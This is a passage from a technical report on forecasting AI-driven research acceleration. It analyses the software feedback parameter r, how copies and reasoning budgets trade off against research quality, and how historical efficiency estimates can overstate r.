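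Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up of all progress is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because experiments also limit the pace. With Davidson and Houlden's exponents, every researcher would have to work about 2.9 times as fast to produce that speed-up (own calculation). This figure is between Kwa's lower bound and the employees' own estimate, so faster staff could account for the whole speed-up. A 1.7-fold improvement in research taste, with no change in how fast staff work, could also account for it.

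### Why the total can't separate copies from quality

The difficulty remains even if the 1.7 is exactly right. In the formula from the previous section, the pace is N^p × Q(b), and a lab's inference use is the number of copies N multiplied by the reasoning budget b. Suppose AI were already doing all the research and one lab's pace had doubled while its inference use had grown tenfold. The lab could have doubled its pace by running ten times as many copies with the same budget per copy, if p was 0.3. It could also have done so by running the same number of copies with ten times the budget per copy, if the quality elasticity was 0.3. Or a better model could have doubled quality by itself, and the extra inference had no effect.

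All three histories fit the same total but lead to different forecasts, because on fixed hardware the gain from a larger budget is one-off, while the gain from a better model may not be. At a real lab, people still do part of the work, so the number and productivity of staff are also unknowns. METR reviewed Anthropic's data on AI usage, and such data could narrow the possibilities, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking. Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because labs tend to adopt better models, more copies and longer reasoning at the same time.

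An experiment could vary the number of AI researchers and the inference each one gets while keeping total inference spending fixed. This design is this reference's own proposal, built on TasteVal's method. Every team would use the same model and have $1,000 of inference to spend on a research problem. A team would have one researcher with the full $1,000, three with about $330 each, ten with $100 each, or thirty with about $33 each. Every team would get the same GPUs for the same number of hours, and its members would share all their results. The experiment would measure how quickly each team reaches a score set by a reference team.

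The quality elasticity over that range is above the parallel exponent if the single researcher does best, and below it if the thirty do. If a team size in between does best, the two are equal at that size. Because total spending is fixed, the comparison measures only the difference between them. To estimate each one, the experimenters would need additional teams that use more inference in total. Comparing ten researchers with $300 each to ten with $100 each would isolate the effect of the reasoning budget, and comparing thirty researchers with $100 each to the same ten with $100 each would isolate the effect of numbers.

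Sharing results matters because the parallel exponent partly measures crowding. Sherburn also tested running a model up to three times and keeping the best run, which resembles adding copies. But each run had its own 40 GPU-hours and used nothing from the others, so the test increased experiments along with reasoning and left out the benefits and drawbacks of working together.

A useful answer wouldn't be very expensive. If the true elasticity is 0.4 and the parallel exponent is 0.3, the difference in pace between thirty researchers and one would be about 40%. Detecting that would take about 12 tasks with six runs each, judging by the uncertainty in Sherburn's forced-thinking result. Testing four team sizes would therefore take 288 runs and cost about $320,000 for inference and GPU time, not counting the coding agents. That is about the cost of 35 of Sherburn's human expert runs (own calculations).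 Adding tasks would help more than adding runs, because most of the uncertainty in Sherburn's multipliers comes from differences between tasks.

The experimenters should repeat the comparison with an older model and with the scores hidden. The older model would show whether better models gain more from reasoning. That is one of the conditions under which the reasoning budget changes the exponent on software as well as the starting pace. Hiding the scores would make the tasks more like frontier research. *Research is exploration* lists how quickly returns to extra reasoning diminish in frontier research as a parameter that still needs estimating.

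## How the quality term changes the software feedback parameter

Until someone runs an experiment like that, forecasters have to estimate the value of quality from historical data on software progress. In most takeoff models, this value affects the forecast through r, the software feedback parameter, and can determine whether r is above or below 1. The historical data are only indirect evidence, because they show how quickly human researchers made training more efficient, while a takeoff model requires an estimate of how much a gain in efficiency adds to the research that AI can do.

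### What the historical data measure

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho start from a standard law of research:

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of a type of software, I is the research input, θ is a constant, and r is λ/β. The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both have been growing exponentially, but the estimate can be far off otherwise.

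The chess engine Stockfish is an example. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its rating, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho converted those gains into equivalent savings in compute. They measured research input by the number of tests contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full law to 255 measurements of efficiency, while allowing for sudden jumps such as the switch to neural networks in 2020, gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the others because Stockfish has the best data.

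Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for computer vision, where the data are much thinner. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had counts of published authors over time but only one figure for progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022. One figure can't determine all the parameters of the law, so they chose broad starting distributions and updated them using that figure. The 90% range for r narrowed from 0.03–37 to 0.8–2.4, with a median of 1.44, close to the 1.45 that simple division gives. This is weak confirmation, because simple division works when growth is steady and exponential, and they had chosen the starting distributions to make that the typical case.

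Data like these constrain the ratio of λ to β more than either parameter alone, but the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on both. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They calculate that each doubling of software would then take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in the way. With the same r of 1.39 but a λ of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take six years (own calculation).

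Ho and Whitfill think both the data and the model are flawed. Their count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are used in transformers. Their alternative measure, based on staff and compute at one company, leaves out academic research. Research effort probably grew more slowly outside the leading companies, so including that effort would raise r. They also point out that economists developed the law for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for one in which the AI workforce grows by orders of magnitude.

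*Estimating Idea Production* gives two more reasons for caution. Researchers may move into a field because it is already progressing quickly, so their numbers may be partly a result of progress. And even 66 years of data on the US economy were not enough to show statistically that the number of researchers had any effect on productivity growth.

The biggest problem for the quality term is that the computer vision data measure training efficiency, not how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute. Epoch AI warns that the data therefore don't exactly match its model of runaway growth. According to Chan and colleagues, it is unclear how to weigh capability gains against efficiency gains, and unknown whether research effort has similar returns for training and inference efficiency. A modeller therefore has to add a conversion from one to the other, and the data used to estimate r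 don't show how large it should be.

### How far r depends on the conversion factor

Davidson and Houlden's final r is proportional to their conversion factor, the number of doublings of copies judged as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. With their other adjustments unchanged:

r = 1.4 × 1.45 × 3/4 × 9/16 × 0.7 × conversion factor ≈ 0.6 × conversion factor

The last adjustment multiplies r by 0.7 to allow for software getting closer to its limits by 2030. Progress accelerates only if the conversion factor is above about 1.67. The table shows what the two sources of evidence imply. Its last column gives a range for r from a third of the median to three times the median, which is as wide in proportion as the original range. All of these figures are this report's own calculations, except the conversion factors of 1.7, 2 and 2.5 and the r of 1.2.

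| Basis for the conversion factor | Conversion factor | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency counted one for one | 1 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Toy machine-learning experiments | 1.7 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Studies of human productivity | 2.5 | 1.5 | 68% |

Using only the toy experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trust more, would put r almost exactly at the threshold. Their range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is wide enough to cover this uncertainty, so the choice of factor doesn't make their forecast wrong. But it accounts for much of the difference between saying that progress probably accelerates and giving acceleration an even chance.

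In an appendix to their paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate r assuming no gains in capability. They again start from 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency brings a smaller gain in runtime efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a trained model, such as storing its parameters at lower precision or sending easy tasks to a smaller model. They conclude that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if AI gets no more capable.

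That range leaves out the three downward adjustments at the end of the main calculation, so it isn't comparable with their main estimate of 1.2. The adjustments account for fixed compute for experiments, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns, and together they multiply r by 0.3. Applying them to the appendix range gives an r of 0.3 to 0.6 (own calculation). This may lower r too much, since some ways of reducing the compute needed to run models don't require large experiments or new hardware. But even without the adjustment for hardware scale, the range would be about 0.5 to 1.05. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, acceleration therefore depends mostly on improving the quality of AI researchers, not just on reducing the compute needed to run them.

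Tadepalli estimates a higher r for efficiency, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) by that of research staff (0.86 a year), both on a logarithmic scale. His model leaves out compute for experiments, which was also growing in those years. Reducing his estimate by a quarter to account for this, as Davidson and Houlden do, would lower r to 0.8 (own calculation).

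### Separating copies from quality

The conversion factor combines two effects that a modeller can keep apart. Let E be training efficiency. Each time it doubles, suppose the number of copies the lab can run doubles h times and the quality of their research doubles m times. Quality here means a multiplier on the pace of progress, so a lab whose researchers are twice as good progresses twice as fast. With p as the parallel exponent and compute fixed, the following condition is this reference's own derivation:

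growth rate of E = constant × (E^h)^p × E^m × E^(−β) = constant × E^(ph + m − β)

r = (ph + m) / β

Progress accelerates if ph + m is greater than β. If quality never improves, m is zero and only the extra copies contribute. If the number of copies never changes, h is zero and the condition becomes m > β, which is the AI Futures Model's condition for acceleration through taste alone.

All the terms have to use the same unit. Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25 is the added difficulty from one doubling of software, and they count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. In units of training efficiency, β is therefore 0.5. Their conversion factor equals h + m/p. With h at 0.5, p at 0.3 and a conversion factor of 2, m is 0.45. This gives:

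r = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.45) / 0.5 = 1.2

A tenfold gain in effective compute then speeds up research by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, which is the figure Davidson got from his median parameters. Forgetting to convert β and using 0.25 would give an r of 2.4.

Ho and Whitfill suggest that focusing on intelligence could raise r, because intelligence may be very valuable in research, or lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Under the formula, changing the unit shouldn't affect r as long as the modeller converts both the boost to research and the added difficulty. With m at 0.45, one doubling of quality takes 2.2 doublings of training efficiency. It therefore brings 2.2 times as much of both as one doubling of training efficiency does, and r stays at 1.2.

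In the next table, h and β stay at 0.5 and p stays at 0.3, while the estimate of quality varies. The values of r were calculated for this report, except for 1.2, which comes from Davidson and Houlden.

| Basis for the estimate of quality | Gain in quality from a tenfold gain in E | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain in quality | None | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lifland's December 2025 estimate of taste | 1.8 times | 0.25 | 0.8 |
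| Davidson's corrected check | 2.2 times | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Toy machine-learning experiments | 2.3 times | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Davidson and Houlden's choice | 2.8 times | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Studies of human productivity | 4 times | 0.60 | 1.5 |

The threshold is a 2.2-fold gain in quality from a tenfold gain in training efficiency, and two of the estimates are almost exactly at that value. The row for Lifland differs from his forecast because he uses a lower β of 0.315, which would raise r to 1.3 if the benefit of extra copies stayed the same. How fast ideas get harder to find therefore matters about as much as how fast taste improves.

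Measuring quality directly also makes the parallel exponent, p, more important. Davidson and Houlden vary p and r independently in their simulations. This is consistent if the conversion factor is fixed, because p then cancels out of r. But p doesn't cancel if m comes from a separate measurement, such as a benchmark of research taste.

After all of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments, training efficiency doubles 0.6 times when human research input doubles. If this figure and an m of 0.45 are both right, r would be 2.1 with a p of 0.15, but only 0.75 with a p of 0.6 (own calculations). Worse crowding, meaning a lower p, raises r here because if efficiency improved even though adding researchers helped very little, ideas can't have been getting harder to find very quickly. That leaves more room for better researchers to speed up progress.

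### Counting quality twice

Davidson and Houlden's conversion factor already turns better research into extra copies, so adding a taste term to their law to account for intelligence would count the same improvement twice.

The effect is large. In Lifland's December 2025 estimate, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of training efficiency, or 0.124 times for each doubling of software as Davidson and Houlden measure it. The conversion factor already includes a gain in quality, so the correct method is to replace that gain with Lifland's, which lowers r in their law from 1.2 to 0.8. Adding Lifland's gain without removing the existing one raises r to 1.7. Each doubling of software would take 4% more time than the last if the gain is replaced, and 11% less if Lifland's is simply added (own calculations).

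A parameter's name doesn't always show whether it includes quality. Tadepalli calls his parameter the returns to efficiency, but his model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so in theory the parameter includes better research on any task that AI can already do. In practice, he mainly measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed test score has fallen, which is little evidence of how much the best models have improved at work beyond the level of the test. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, so adding a term for it would be reasonable if the term covered only gains his data miss.

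Chan and colleagues use a simpler rule in one version of their model, where all software progress takes the form of better training and the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It amounts to a conversion factor of 1, which already includes some gain in quality. With h at 0.5 and p at 0.3, half of each doubling of researchers would be actual copies and the other half would correspond to an m of 0.15 (own calculation). If capability gains are worth more than this, as they suggest may be the case, a modeller should replace 0.15 with the higher value instead of adding the two.

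### Counting larger reasoning budgets as efficiency

The estimated historical growth rate can also be too high. If a new model scores better than last year's partly because it thinks for ten times as long, someone who compares the scores with training compute alone will credit the whole improvement to better algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the compute used in their final training runs. Its estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency range from fourfold to eightfold, depending on the method and on which family of models is used to estimate the relation between compute and capability. Together, the 95% intervals range from no gain to a tenfold gain. The analysis leaves out distilled models. These learn from another model's outputs, so their own training compute understates the compute behind their capabilities. Training compute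 is also an understatement for models that reason at length, because it doesn't include the compute they use to answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that measured efficiency improves fivefold a year while reasoning budgets triple. At the rates Villalobos and Atkinson found, tripling the budget is equivalent to using 1.7 to 3 times as much training compute. The algorithms would then have improved only 1.7 to 2.9 times. Dividing that rate of improvement by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff gives an r between 0.6 and 1.2, instead of 1.9 without the correction (own calculations). The true correction could be smaller, because learning to use a long reasoning budget well is itself an algorithmic advance.

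To separate the two, researchers would have to compare old and new models using the same inference compute. They would need to do this at several budgets, since a reasoning model may be no better than its predecessor on short answers but much better on long ones. The budgets that matter most for a given lab are those its AI researchers would use.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithmic progress may need ever more training compute, which supports Davidson and Houlden's deduction for a fixed scale of hardware. The paper tested individual innovations in training language models, and most of them brought small gains that were the same at every scale. Together, these gains improved efficiency less than tenfold, which was about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute.

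Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth that treat these inputs differently. The last column shows each estimate divided by his growth rate for research staff (own calculation).

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Training compute needed for fixed performance in language models | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
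| Training compute needed for fixed performance in image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Gains in training language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

The first estimate best suits a model of AI researchers on fixed hardware, because it counts the extra compute when an AI needs more tokens to reach the score. But it relies on the prices of a small set of open-weight models from April 2024 to November 2025, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. That interval alone would allow an r from 0.5 to 2.2 (own calculation). The estimate also measures the cost of reaching a fixed standard, so it is better evidence of how fast AI gets cheaper than of how fast its capabilities improve.

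Raw prices would be much worse evidence. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level and task. Dividing these rates by the growth in staff would give an r of between 2.6 and 7.9 (own calculation). But part of the fall came from cheaper hardware, which a lab with fixed chips can't count on.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth rate of efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. An error in how reasoning is treated in the data would therefore affect the result more than most other errors in his model.

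Larger reasoning budgets would enter Davidson and Houlden's calculation through the factor of 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run. If half of that factor, on a logarithmic scale, reflected larger budgets, r would fall from 1.2 to 1.0; if all of it did, r would fall to 0.83 (own calculations). Davidson and Houlden lower r because compute for experiments stops growing, but make no separate deduction for inference compute, which also stops growing in their scenario.

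The same extra inference can distort the other side of the ratio. When a lab uses AI for research, the compute that runs it is part of the research input. Counting only human staff therefore underestimates how fast that input has grown and makes the estimate of r too high. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates will need data on how companies divide their research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Estimating the quality term would also require companies to report how much inference compute each task receives.

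### Mistaking a one-off gain for a higher r

On fixed hardware, moving to a better reasoning budget usually speeds up progress once without changing r. Even with correct measurements of efficiency, a forecaster can mistake the acceleration during a move to longer reasoning for evidence of a higher r.

With Davidson and Houlden's median parameters, each doubling of software takes 96.6% as long as the last. If a lab gradually moves to its best reasoning budget over five doublings, and this makes research 1.5 times as fast, each of those doublings takes only 89% as long as the one before. A forecaster who knew that p was 0.3 but not that the budget had changed would infer an r of 2.3. If the same change took ten doublings, the inferred r would be 1.6 (own calculations).

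After the move, the true r is still 1.2. Over the next twenty doublings of software, the pace of progress would double, but the forecaster using an r of 2.3 would expect it to rise tenfold (own calculation). Both figures leave out the limits that eventually lower r.

Reasoning budgets can't keep growing on fixed hardware the way efficiency can. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a day of human research corresponds to 500,000 tokens, this is enough for 20 million AI researchers. Raising the reasoning budget per researcher tenfold would leave two million, and raising it tenfold seven times would leave two (own calculation). Better software can slow this decline by reducing the compute needed per token, but the lab is then using the saved compute for longer reasoning instead of more copies.

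Real labs are also buying more chips, so at present they can raise the reasoning budget per task and the number of copies together. A one-off gain from longer reasoning can therefore be spread over several years of growing compute and be mistaken for a steady trend. Records of inference compute per task would help forecasters tell the difference. If research keeps speeding up after the budget per task levels off, longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation. If the speedup fades at that point even though software keeps improving as before, the larger budget probably caused much of the earlier acceleration.
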